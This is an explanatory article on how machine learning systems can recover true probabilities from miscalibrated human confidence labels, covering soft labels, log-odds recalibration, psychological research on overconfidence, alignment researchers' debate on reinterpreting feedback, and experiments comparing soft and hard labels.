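# Learning from overconfident or miscalibrated human feedback: inferring the true probabilities behind labels

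## What does it mean to learn from a miscalibrated supervisor?

Many machine learning systems learn from human judgements. A person, called the supervisor, labels items such as X-rays, photographs or chatbot answers, and training adjusts the system until its outputs resemble those labels. Some supervisors also report how sure they are, as a probability, a point on a rating scale or a phrase like "almost certain". These reports can help because a hesitant label deserves less weight than a firm one, but people who say they are 95% sure are often right much less than 95% of the time. The system therefore has to infer how likely a label is to be correct when a particular supervisor says "95%" about a particular kind of item.

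A hard label is a bare answer, such as yes or no. A soft label gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.95 for yes and 0.05 for no. Researchers commonly get soft labels by asking one supervisor how sure they are, or by asking many supervisors for hard labels and taking the share who gave each answer. For example, each of the 10,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10H has a soft label averaged from 47 to 63 hard labels. Neither method guarantees the right probabilities. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, reserve the term "clean soft label" for the actual probability of each answer given the item, which only an oracle would know. They call a doctor's subjective confidence in a diagnosis a corrupted soft label, which may or may not be close to the clean one.

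A supervisor can be miscalibrated only about questions that have a correct answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that a supervisor's judgement can play in training a language model: extension, evidence and authority. Miscalibration is a problem for the evidence role. If a supervisor's word settles the matter, as a customer's word settles which soup they would like, there is no independent fact to compare their confidence with. An item has a known answer if someone has established such a fact without relying on the supervisor.

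### Calibration, discrimination and log odds

A supervisor is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) puts this in terms of forecasts: among all the occasions on which a forecaster said *p*, the outcome should have happened on a fraction *p* of them. The supervisor's calibration map is the function that takes each reported confidence to the observed frequency. It leaves a calibrated supervisor's numbers unchanged but pulls an overconfident supervisor's numbers towards the middle, so that 95% might become 75% and 5% might become 25%. Recalibration means replacing each report with the value the map gives for it.

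Discrimination is distinct from calibration. It measures how well the reports distinguish true items from false ones, whatever the numbers are. Suppose a supervisor assigns 99% to every true statement and 98% to every false one. The supervisor is badly calibrated, because every statement given 98% is false, but discriminates perfectly, so anyone who knew the habit could identify the right answer every time.

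The natural scale for comparing reports is log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). On this scale 50% is 0, 75% is 1.10 and 95% is 2.94. A supervisor who says 95% and is right 75% of the time has overstated the evidence by a factor of about 2.7, a larger error than the gap of twenty percentage points suggests. Log odds from independent pieces of evidence add together, so the overstatements do too. Suppose a question starts at even odds and two such supervisors both say 95% yes. Suppose also that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that given the true answer, one supervisor's mistakes don't help predict the other's. A system that takes the reports at face value will calculate odds of 361 to 1, when the supervisors' records support only 9 to 1. It will therefore estimate its chance of being wrong at about one in 360 instead of one in ten.

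### What a 95% label costs

Log loss, the standard penalty for a probabilistic prediction, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the true outcome. The penalty is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one, and it grows without limit as the probability given to the truth approaches zero. The comparison below shows the log loss for the supervisor who says 95% on items of which 75% prove right, and for two alternatives on the same items.

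| Stated confidence | Loss when right (75% of items) | Loss when wrong (25% of items) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Taken at face value, the label does worse than a coin toss, even though three in four of the supervisor's answers are correct. Each wrong answer adds a loss of 3.00, and the small improvements on the correct answers don't make up for it. In this example, reports between 50% and about 92% do better than the coin toss, and higher reports do worse.

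Keeping only the hard label does not solve the problem, because a hard label is in effect a soft label of 100%. A model that learned to predict even 99% on these items would have an expected loss of 1.16.

A model trained on such reports with log loss learns to reproduce them, including their overconfidence. Log loss is a proper loss, which *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) defines as one where a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* minimises their expected loss by stating *p*. Developers like proper losses because they draw a model towards the truth when the targets are actual outcomes. If a fraction *p* of the outcomes are yes, the average loss for an output *q* is −*p* ln *q* − (1−*p*) ln(1−*q*), which is smallest at *q* = *p*. If the supervisor's report *r* replaces the outcomes, the loss becomes −*r* ln *q* − (1−*r*) ln(1−*q*), which is smallest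 at *q* = *r*, so the model learns 95%. The true 75% does not enter the calculation, and collecting a million more labels from the same person only brings the model closer to 95%.

Experimental results are broadly consistent with the algebra. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on human soft labels mirror human uncertainty throughout training, more closely than models trained on hard labels or synthetic soft labels. The paper presents this as a benefit and cites earlier work in which human soft labels improved both calibration and robustness. Human uncertainty is worth copying when the picture really is ambiguous, but models copy misplaced confidence just as well.

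The usual check may also miss the problem. Developers often test a model's calibration against the majority vote of several supervisors, but *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that a model can pass this test while remaining badly miscalibrated against the full spread of their answers. For example, if 70% of supervisors say yes to each item in a batch, the majority vote is always yes, so a model that assigns near-certainty to yes looks almost perfectly calibrated.

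### A calibrated report can still be uninformative

Calibrated labels can still differ from the true probabilities, so calibration alone is not a sufficient goal. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster there says "30%" every morning without looking out of the window. Over the year the forecasts are calibrated, but they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Ushio and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, and a 1998 theorem of Foster and Vohra implies that a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the outcome.

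*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes the distinction exact by splitting expected log loss into a sum of parts. One part is miscalibration, the gap between each report and the frequency behind it. Another, the grouping term, is the loss from information about the item that is missing from the report, as when a supervisor gives the same number to items that really differ. The rest is uncertainty that nobody could remove with the information available. Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration, which in the table above is the difference between 0.79 and 0.56.

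Their example has two equally common kinds of item. The answer is yes for 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A supervisor who says 50% about everything is perfectly calibrated and has a log loss of 0.69. We can add a second supervisor who can tell the two kinds apart but is wildly overconfident, saying 99.9% for the first and 0.1% for the second. The second supervisor's raw reports also have a log loss of 0.69, so by this measure the two are equally useless. After recalibration, the first supervisor's loss stays at 0.69 while the second's drops to 0.33, the lowest possible for these items. An overconfident supervisor who can tell the items apart is therefore far more useful to a learning system than a calibrated one who can't, provided the system can learn how to convert the reports into true probabilities.

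Developers who mistake calibrated reports for true probabilities can also misjudge how hard a task is. Ushio and colleagues study how to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, from soft labels alone. The estimate averages the probability of the less likely answer over all items. With the constant 50% reports from the example, the estimate is 50%, which would mean that no classifier could beat guessing, but the true Bayes error is 10%.

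A calibrated model may still not give the true probability of a single item. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that such a model may ignore parts of its input and average over cases with quite different probabilities, and that nobody observes those probabilities directly. *Beyond calibration* (2022) states that estimating them is impossible in general, but gives a lower bound on the information lost through grouping. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid considers a forecaster who must stay calibrated on every subset of days that an examiner could pick out using the forecaster's own background information. Any two sets of forecasts that pass this test must be essentially identical, but Dawid still concludes that no definitive risk attaches to a single individual.

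The "true probability behind a label" is how often labels are right across a group of items, not a property of a single item. The group can be all items on which this supervisor gives the same report. The calibration map gives that frequency for each report, and a system can estimate it. The group can also be all items that share everything the system can observe. That frequency is harder to estimate and changes whenever the system observes more.

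### Treating the report as an observation

A system can avoid copying the supervisor's number by treating "95% yes" as evidence, weighted by how much more often the supervisor says it when the answer is yes than when it is no. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and 75% of the items labeled "95% yes" were in fact yes. The supervisor then gives that label three times as often to yes items as to no items, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of yes by 3. The calculation doesn't use the 95% itself, so any other label given at the same rates would have the same effect. If those rates hold in a new batch where only one item in ten is a yes, the system should assign a 25% probability of yes to an item labeled "95% yes".

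This works only if the designers left the meaning of the feedback open to revision, and most training set-ups fix it in advance. In *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda from 2020, Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how to leave it open. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour in a broad sense, and his main example is a child learning a language. The child hears speech full of slips, gets corrections from adults who are sometimes mistaken, and learns grammar rules that hold only most of the time. Children still learn to speak correctly without a gold standard. Demski writes that any single piece of feedback is suspect, since teachers err, dictionaries have spelling mistakes and reward signals can be corrupt.

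Demski draws two requirements from this that are easy to confuse. With uncertain feedback, a supervisor can state less than full certainty and the system takes that into account, as soft labels already allow. With reinterpretable feedback, the system can revise its interpretation of feedback, including feedback it received long ago. In a follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski calls uncertain feedback helpful but adds that people can have systematic biases, and that untangling those takes reinterpretable feedback. The 95% supervisor, for example, can use uncertain feedback to concede a 5% chance of error, but the 5% is itself wrong. Asking how sure they are of the 95% would just produce another estimate from the same miscalibrated person.

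The second requirement is much harder to meet, because a system that learns what feedback means has no fixed loss function to learn it with. Its standard for judging interpretations presumably comes from more feedback, which is also suspect. Demski proposed learning at all of these levels at once and sketched a design built from quantilizers. A quantilizer is a deliberately mild optimiser that ranks candidate outputs by some measure of value and picks at random from the top few per cent. A flaw in the measure therefore does less damage than it would if the system always picked the top candidate. In the sketch, further quantilizers supply the measure of value, the pool of candidates and the cut-off, and the designer looks for an arrangement that reproduces itself when the process runs again.

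Demski says the design failed on the point that matters here, because someone still has to translate each piece of feedback into an update, and that translation never changes, however much the system later learns about interpreting people. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman note the same shortfall in their review. They also object that learning a mapping from the feedback people give to what they really mean restates the problem if no feedback about the mapping can be trusted either. That objection seems right for values or good prose, but it has less force for confidence reports because some items have known answers. A few hundred of those can show how often the supervisor is right when reporting "95%", without relying on anyone's opinion of the supervisor.

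### Is a fixed interpretation good enough?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed starting instead from the assumption that the person is trying to communicate, so that their choice of words carries information beyond its literal meaning. In a game from his post *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, Alice holds a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and may send Bob one of three messages: that her object is round, that it is red, or "This is not a pipe". Taken literally, "red" makes the triangle and the circle equally likely. But Alice wants Bob to guess right and would have said "round" if she held the circle, so "red" must mean the triangle. By the same reasoning, the pipe message must mean the square, even though it literally tells Bob nothing.

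With a supervisor, the listener asks what state of mind would lead that person to say "95%" and not "80%" or "certain". Answering this requires a decent model of how people choose their words, and Wentworth says that real people do not reason as neatly as Alice. He writes that the approach leaves the core problems of alignment unsolved but might create a basin of convergence, in which a system that starts with a roughly right model of the human can correct the remaining errors. He also shows that the game has many solutions, because any code works if both players know it. This is a problem for interpreting confidence reports, where the difficulty is that the listener does not know the supervisor's code.

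Demski replied that this was the wrong place to start, because a system with a particular model of communication built in can never get beyond that model. If the model is wrong about people, the system stays wrong. Wentworth largely agreed, and conceded that there was essentially no theory showing that a system would get beyond its first model.

Rohin Shah doubted that such generality was necessary. He suggested that designers could perhaps specify a good enough interpretation of feedback and replace it when it stops working. His example was Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption in preference learning, under which people choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. Shah suspected that it succeeds simply because it treats feedback as uncertain. Commenting on Wentworth's post, he added that cleverer interpretations carry risks too, since some research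 had found that taking people literally can be more robust than assuming they are skilled teachers. He thought this was probably because a literal interpretation doesn't rule out things that people sometimes mean.

Demski's answer, which applies directly to overconfidence, was that Boltzmann rationality treats the most common choice as the best one. It therefore goes wrong wherever errors are more common than correct answers, as they are in many of the situations that psychologists of bias study. Shah accepted this and said that designers should update the model as systems grow more capable. They still disagreed about whether people would notice in time that an interpretation had failed.

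For confidence reports, the sensible position is probably between the two. A system that estimates a supervisor's calibration map from data is reinterpreting feedback, because each new estimate changes what every old "95%" means. But the designer chose the form of the map beforehand and assumed that the map stays the same from one batch to the next. Those choices are a fixed interpretation of Shah's kind, and whether they are good enough depends on how people err.

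Demski has since widened his demand. He now argues that predictions and evidence are the same kind of thing, so a judgement can be evidence about other judgements and also be tested against them. On this view, a supervisor's "95%" supports a conclusion about the item, and later findings about the item count for or against the supervisor. He also argues that trainers need to be able to give feedback directly on a system's hypotheses, because ordinary feedback can never rule out some bad ones. One is that the truth is whatever the supervisor reports. This hypothesis fits every label in the training data perfectly, including the overconfident ones, so a system trained only on those labels has no evidence against it.

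## How miscalibrated are people, and what does that do to a model trained on their labels?

Psychologists usually measure calibration with quiz questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. The participant picks an answer and gives the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. The experimenter then groups the answers by stated probability and finds the fraction that are correct in each group to estimate the participant's calibration map.

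*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early experiments and found overconfidence in most of them. Forty military personnel at the Defense Intelligence School were substantially overconfident on 50 questions, and so were the staff of a research institute and a group of British undergraduates. Calibration was worst when people knew nothing useful. They were right 53% of the time when judging whether European or Asian children had drawn a sketch, and 47% of the time when judging whether a stock would be up or down three weeks later. Their stated confidence did not predict which answers were right.

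Expertise alone doesn't seem to improve calibration much. In a 1962 study, undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists judged from personality test profiles whether each patient had entered hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates were right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 78%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both halves and were no better calibrated in their own field.

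People are even more overconfident when they estimate numbers. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time.

### Hard questions, easy questions and the weather

People are overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The psychologists and students in the 1962 study were underconfident on the easiest profiles, where they were right 87% of the time but their average confidence was 83%.

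People are less confident on harder questions, but they adjust too little. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91. To check that they had not created the effect by sorting questions after the fact, the researchers gave a hard test to 48 new people and an easy one to 45 others. The results were essentially the same.

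A single calibration map per supervisor can mislead because a person's calibration can vary with the difficulty of the item. In a 1960 experiment, five listeners identified words through noise and rated their confidence. They looked well calibrated on average, but they were overconfident about the hard-to-hear words and underconfident about the clear ones. The accuracy of answers given with 100% confidence also varies between tasks. Students in a classroom exam who put 100% on one of four answers were right 98.7% of the time. In a stock market study, participants put 100% on one of five outcomes in only 40 of 7,896 forecasts, and 12 of those 40 were right.

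Weather forecasting is the main exception. The US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from around the country in 1967 and 1968. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the nearest period, the stated probability differed from the observed frequency by an average of three percentage points. The average gap was five points for the most distant period.

Weather forecasters may be well calibrated because they state probabilities every working day and soon find out whether it rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this explanation was plausible but wanted more research. Some evidence for it comes from a 1958 experiment in which 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. The experimenters showed them their calibration curves after each session, and by the fifth session their calibration error had fallen by 48% on average. In a control group that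 saw only a tally of its own responses, the error rose by 36%. Most people who label data for machine learning are probably closer to the control group, since they seldom find out which of their labels were wrong.

Feedback does not remove every distortion. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most probability levels. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, because the public is more forgiving when forecast rain doesn't come than when rain comes without warning.

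### Three meanings of overconfidence

Researchers also use "overconfidence" for things that have little to do with confidence in a particular answer. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three meanings:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five questions right and actually got three.
- **Overplacement** is thinking that you did better compared with other people than you did.
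- **Overprecision** is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate, as with the ranges that are too narrow.

Moore and Healy counted about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence as examining overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision. The three don't increase and decrease together. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Overprecision is more persistent. Changing how the question is asked can reduce it, but the variations that Moore and Healy reviewed did not make people underprecise.

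When a supervisor labels items one at a time, overestimation and overprecision are the same error. A supervisor who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur overrates both their performance on that question and the precision of their knowledge. Overplacement would matter mainly if a system asked supervisors to rank themselves against their colleagues and weighted their labels by those rankings.

Moore and Healy also show that sensible reasoning can produce much of the pattern. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz and comes out feeling that she got 9. The feeling is informative but imprecise, and is probably so high partly by chance, so her best estimate lies somewhere between 5 and 9. Estimates made this way will be too low on average after an easy quiz, when most people did well, and too high after a hard one. She knows even less about everyone else's score, so her estimate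 for them stays closer to 5, and after an easy quiz she concludes that she beat them. Both estimates are reasonable given what she knows, but a researcher who can see the real scores from the easy quiz will find underestimation and overplacement.

### How much of it is a bias in what people believe?

Random noise in the reports can have a similar effect. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, started from an apparent contradiction between two lines of research. Some researchers had looked at what people reported for items with a known objective probability and found the reports too cautious, while others had looked at how often people were right at each reported probability and found the reports too extreme. Erev and his colleagues showed that random errors in turning a belief into a number can produce both findings, even when the beliefs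 are perfectly calibrated.

In an invented example, a supervisor judges three equally common kinds of item. She privately believes that they have a 60%, 75% and 90% chance of being correct, and she is exactly right. But she reports her actual belief only half the time, and otherwise reports one of the other two numbers at random. Of the items she reports at 90%, half really are 90% items, a quarter are 75% items and a quarter are 60% items, so the share that prove correct is 0.5 × 90% + 0.25 × 75% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 79%.

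| Items grouped by | Average report | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Report of 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Report of 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Report of 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Belief of 90% | 79% | 90% |
| Belief of 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Belief of 60% | 71% | 60% |

The supervisor has no bias, but she looks overconfident at the top of the scale when the data are grouped by report, and underconfident there when the same data are grouped by belief. An extreme report is more likely than a moderate one to contain an error in the extreme direction, so the truth behind it tends to lie nearer the middle.

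The ends of the scale can also create a hard-easy effect. On a quiz where confidence runs from 50% to 100%, someone with no idea of the answer should say 50%, so any error in their stated confidence makes them look overconfident. Someone who certainly knows the answer should say 100%, so any error makes them look underconfident.

Some of the measured overconfidence may also come from the choice of questions. Quiz writers like questions that mislead people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and Lichtenstein and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can be well calibrated on a set made mostly of such questions. But according to Harvey (1997), some overconfidence remains after researchers correct for the choice of questions. Harvey also objects that people who explain overconfidence as a statistical artefact seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from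 what psychologists set out to explain.

Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that a famous survey result does not prove overplacement, because fully rational people could give the same answers. In that survey, by Ola Svenson, 77% of Swedish participants considered themselves safer drivers than the median.

Their working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), gives an example. A population contains equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skilled drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Nobody knows their own skill at the start. After one period, 60% of the drivers have not caused an accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them should believe they are highly skilled with probability 5/9, medium with probability 3/9 and low with probability 1/9. That 60% of the population will therefore rate themselves above average without anyone making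 an error. The other 40% have caused an accident and believe they are low-skilled with probability 2/3 and medium with probability 1/3. Averaged over everybody, the beliefs match the real distribution of skill exactly.

The argument shows that this kind of data can't establish overconfidence, but people may still be overconfident. *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, by Benoit, Dubra and Moore, reports two experiments designed to avoid this problem, in which people still ranked themselves too high relative to others on easy quizzes. A population of rational people who cared only about money could not have produced the results. The argument also concerns how people rank themselves, so it has little bearing on a supervisor who says "95%" about an X-ray.

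Some of the measured overconfidence is therefore probably noise and some is probably a real bias, but nobody has settled how much of it is each. The dispute mostly doesn't matter for a learning system, because recalibration uses only how often labels are right at each reported confidence. If 79% of a supervisor's "90%" labels are right, the system should treat them as 79%, whether she overrates her knowledge, types carelessly or has had a run of trick questions.

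The cause does matter when circumstances change. Suppose the noisy supervisor in the example gets an easier batch, in which the true probability is 90% for eight items in ten and the other two kinds make up one in ten each. Her habits are the same, but about 88% of her "90%" labels will now be right, and a system that still reads them as 79% will correct too much. The cause also matters when she reports on the same item several times. If her errors are random and independent, averaging the reports will cancel much of the noise, but it won't remove a bias in what she believes.

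The frequency of miscalibration is also hard to measure. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an assessor who says 20% when she should say 35% and 80% when she should say 70%. In preliminary simulations, her chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test was as high as one in two.

### Training classifiers on distorted labels

de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, tested what happens to a model when its soft labels contain errors like these. They needed data for which they knew the right probabilities, so they made some from 17 public datasets. For each one they trained a model on the real data and treated its answers as the truth. They then hid some of the input features, filled them in at random 1,000 times and recorded how often each answer came up. These frequencies served as correct soft labels for anyone who could see only the remaining features.

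They distorted the probability of the most likely answer in four ways that psychologists have described, using the formula *p* + (*β*/*ε*) sin(*επp*), where *p* is the correct probability and *β* sets the direction and strength of the distortion. Setting *ε* to 1 shifts every probability in the same direction, and setting it to 2 pushes probabilities away from the middle or towards it. The table gives the average distortion at the strongest setting, |*β*| = 0.3, but the actual amount varied randomly from item to item.

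| Pattern | 75% becomes | 25% becomes | Effect on classifiers trained on the soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overprediction: probabilities too high | 96% | 46% | Ensembles get steadily worse; some single classifiers improve |
| Underprediction: probabilities too low | 54% | 4% | Ensembles get steadily worse |
| Overextremity: too close to 0 or 1 | 90% | 10% | Ensembles get steadily worse; some single classifiers improve |
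| Underextremity: too close to 50% | 60% | 40% | Ensembles get steadily worse |

The soft-label ensembles were compared with ensembles that kept only the most probable answer from each label. Each ensemble averages the predictions of classifiers trained on different samples of the data. Before the labels were distorted, the soft-label ensembles did significantly better with three of the four types of classifier tested and about equally well with the fourth. They also had the highest AUC under all four patterns of miscalibration, when both kinds of ensemble used the distorted labels. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

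That is encouraging, but AUC measures only discrimination, so an overconfident model can still score well on it. De Vries and Thierens also measured the distance between the predicted and correct probabilities, which is what matters when the probabilities themselves will be used. On this measure, the soft-label ensembles still did better when the items were highly uncertain. When there was less uncertainty, the two kinds of ensemble performed more similarly.

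Oddly, when items were less uncertain, mild overprediction or overextremity in the labels brought the soft-label ensembles' predictions closer to the correct probabilities. This may be because the ensembles were underconfident to begin with, and the exaggerated labels happened to offset that. It would be unwise to rely on this effect.

The amount of data matters too. In a simpler simulation, de Vries and Thierens estimated the centre of a cluster of points using either soft labels with random noise or hard labels with none. The soft labels worked better up to about 50 points, and the hard labels worked better after that. Each soft label carries more information, but enough hard labels convey the same information without the noise.

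They also tried the methods on real medical data. Experts had judged from hospital records whether patients had a urinary tract infection and rated their confidence in each judgement. On 717 of these cases, the best soft-label and hard-label ensembles were equally good at predicting the experts' answers, but the soft-label models came much closer to the experts' confidence. However, the records didn't include the true answers, so a model would score well for copying any overconfidence from the experts.

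### Are soft labels better, or just more correct?

Collecting soft labels for an existing dataset also fixes some of its mistakes, so a model trained on the new labels may improve simply because fewer of them are wrong. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separates this effect from the effect of the uncertainty in the soft labels. The researchers recruited 480 people to relabel two sets of digit images, one handwritten and one synthetic, with about six people per image. For each digit from 0 to 9, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers chose this format over numerical confidence because people are poorly calibrated when they give numbers.

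They trained the same small networks on the original labels, on the majority vote from the new answers, and on soft labels made from those answers. The majority vote includes the corrections but not the uncertainty, so any further improvement from soft labels must come from the uncertainty. The table shows the results for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, on images where people disagreed. Accuracy is how often the network agrees with the new majority answer. Divergence is the extra log loss from using the network's probabilities in place of the distribution of people's answers, so lower is better.

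| Training labels | Accuracy, handwritten | Divergence, handwritten | Accuracy, synthetic | Divergence, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority vote | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft, "unsure" counts half | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |
| Soft, "unsure" counts as "yes" | 77.2% | 0.66 | 65.5% | 0.47 |

On the handwritten digits, training on corrected labels did not change accuracy, and soft labels added about three points. On the synthetic digits, where people disagreed with the original label for a third of the images, corrected labels and soft labels each added four to five points. Divergence improved much more. Where people agreed, LeNet's divergence was about the same with soft labels as with the majority vote.

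Correcting labels affects testing as well as training. On the disputed handwritten digits, models scored about three points higher against the new labels than against the original ones, whichever set they had been trained on. Researchers who changed the training and test labels at the same time could easily credit that gain to soft labels.

Whether "unsure" counted as half a vote or a full one made little difference, which suggests that a rough discount may be good enough for this task. But the divergence measures how well a model matches people, not whether those people were too sure of themselves. The usual check against majority votes, described earlier, can even show an improvement when calibration against the actual split of answers has worsened. In a toy problem from *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, adjusting a model's confidence to fit the majority votes cut its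 calibration error against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its error against the actual split from 6.26% to 9.64%.

### Asking each person for probabilities

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people directly for probabilities when labeling low-resolution photographs from CIFAR-10. Most of the photographs had caused disagreement in CIFAR-10H. For each one, participants gave the most likely category and its probability, a second category and its probability if they wished, and any categories that the picture definitely did not show. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has about six of these soft labels for each of 1,000 images. The participants' first choice matched the official label about 84% of the time, and one of their top two choices matched it 92% of the time.

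The researchers then trained networks on 7,000 images, changing the labels on only 900 of them. The table shows the results on held-out CIFAR-10H images, averaged over three network designs. Cross-entropy is the average log loss against the soft labels, and lower is better for both measures.

| Labels on the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 2.03 | 0.28 |
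| Equal probability for every category | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10H: about 51 hard labels per image | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10S: about 6 soft labels per image | 1.37 | 0.20 |

Six people giving probabilities were about as useful as 51 people giving answers without probabilities. However, labels that gave every category the same probability reduced the calibration error just as much, even though they contain no information about the pictures. Much of the calibration benefit apparently came from making the networks less certain about difficult images, which almost any softening of the labels would have done. But the human labels also brought the cross-entropy well below what the uniform labels achieved.

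The advantage of asking for probabilities is clearer when few people are available. With one person's label per image, calibration error on held-out CIFAR-10S labels was 0.38 for networks trained on probabilities (soft labels) and 0.45 for networks trained on bare answers (hard labels), although the margins of error overlap. But each soft label took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a hard label, so six soft labels took about twice as long as 51 hard ones. Collins and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their soft labels are worth the extra time.

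Collins and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were useful by ignoring them and splitting the label equally between each person's top two categories. Cross-entropy on CIFAR-10H rose from 1.28 to 1.30, well within the margin of error, and calibration error was 0.18 either way. The difference was somewhat larger on their own held-out labels, where cross-entropy was 2.36 with the stated probabilities and 2.45 without them, and they conclude that the probabilities do help. Even so, most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which second category a person considered plausible, rather than from the probability they gave it.

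## How can the true probabilities be recovered when some answers are known?

The obvious way to estimate a supervisor's calibration map is to include some items with known answers and count how often the supervisor is right at each level of confidence. *The expected value of frequency calibration* (Clemen and Murphy, 1990) shows how to calculate the value of this kind of recalibration, using US rain forecasts as an example.

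Counting works poorly at confidence levels the supervisor rarely uses. A supervisor who has said 95% a hundred times may have said 85% only four times, which is too few for a reliable estimate of how often the 85% answers are correct. The system needs an assumption about the shape of the calibration map so that it can use answers at one level of confidence to interpret those at others.

### A map with two parameters

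A common choice is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

*p* = expit(logit(*r*)/*c* − *b*)

Here *r* is the probability of yes that the supervisor reports, and *p* is the recalibrated probability. Logit converts a probability to log odds, and expit does the reverse. The parameter *c* is the factor by which the supervisor inflates the evidence, and *b* measures their bias towards yes. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 0, *p* equals *r*.

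The supervisor whose "95%" labels are right 75% of the time reports log odds of 2.94, but an accuracy of 75% corresponds to 1.10, so *c* is about 2.68. The table applies the map to the supervisor's other reports, first with no bias and then with a moderate bias towards yes.

| Reported probability of yes | Recalibrated, *b* = 0 | Recalibrated, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 77% |
| 95% | 75% | 65% |
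| 80% | 63% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 41% |
| 5% | 25% | 17% |

Without the bias, correction reduces every report's log odds by the same proportion, but the drop in percentage points varies. A report of 95% drops by 20 points, one of 99% by 14, and one of 60% by 6. With the bias, a report of "80% yes" provides no information about the answer.

The system fits the map by choosing the values of *c* and *b* that minimize total log loss on the known answers. This is ordinary logistic regression with the reported log odds as the only input. All the reports contribute to the same two parameters, so a record made up mostly of 80% labels still provides some information about the 95% ones.

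The bias term also accounts for changes in how common yes answers are. In the earlier example, "95% yes" meant 75% when yes and no were equally common, and 25% when only one item in ten was a yes. The supervisor's habits were the same in both batches. The map for the second batch has the same *c*, but its *b* is higher by 2.2, the difference between the log odds of the two base rates.

Reports of exactly 100% can't be corrected this way because their log odds are infinite, and remain infinite when divided by 2.68. The usual workaround is to replace 100% with a slightly lower number, but the result depends on the number chosen. For this supervisor, 99.9% becomes 93% and 99.99% becomes 97%. The accuracy of "100%" labels also varies widely between tasks, as described earlier, so it is probably safer to treat them as a separate category and count how often they are right.

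### Isotonic regression

The two-parameter map will be wrong for a supervisor who is well calibrated up to 80% and badly miscalibrated above it. Isotonic regression assumes only that higher reports never mean lower probabilities. Among the maps that satisfy this condition, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the known answers.

The method works by pooling. Suppose that a supervisor's labels fall into four groups of equal size:

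| Report | Share correct | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Going up the list, the values rise from 0.55 to 0.70, then fall to 0.64. The method treats the drop as sampling error and replaces both 0.70 and 0.64 with their average, 0.67. If that average were below 0.55, the method would pool that group too. The last group is higher, so it stays the same. If the groups had different sizes, the larger one would count for more in the average.

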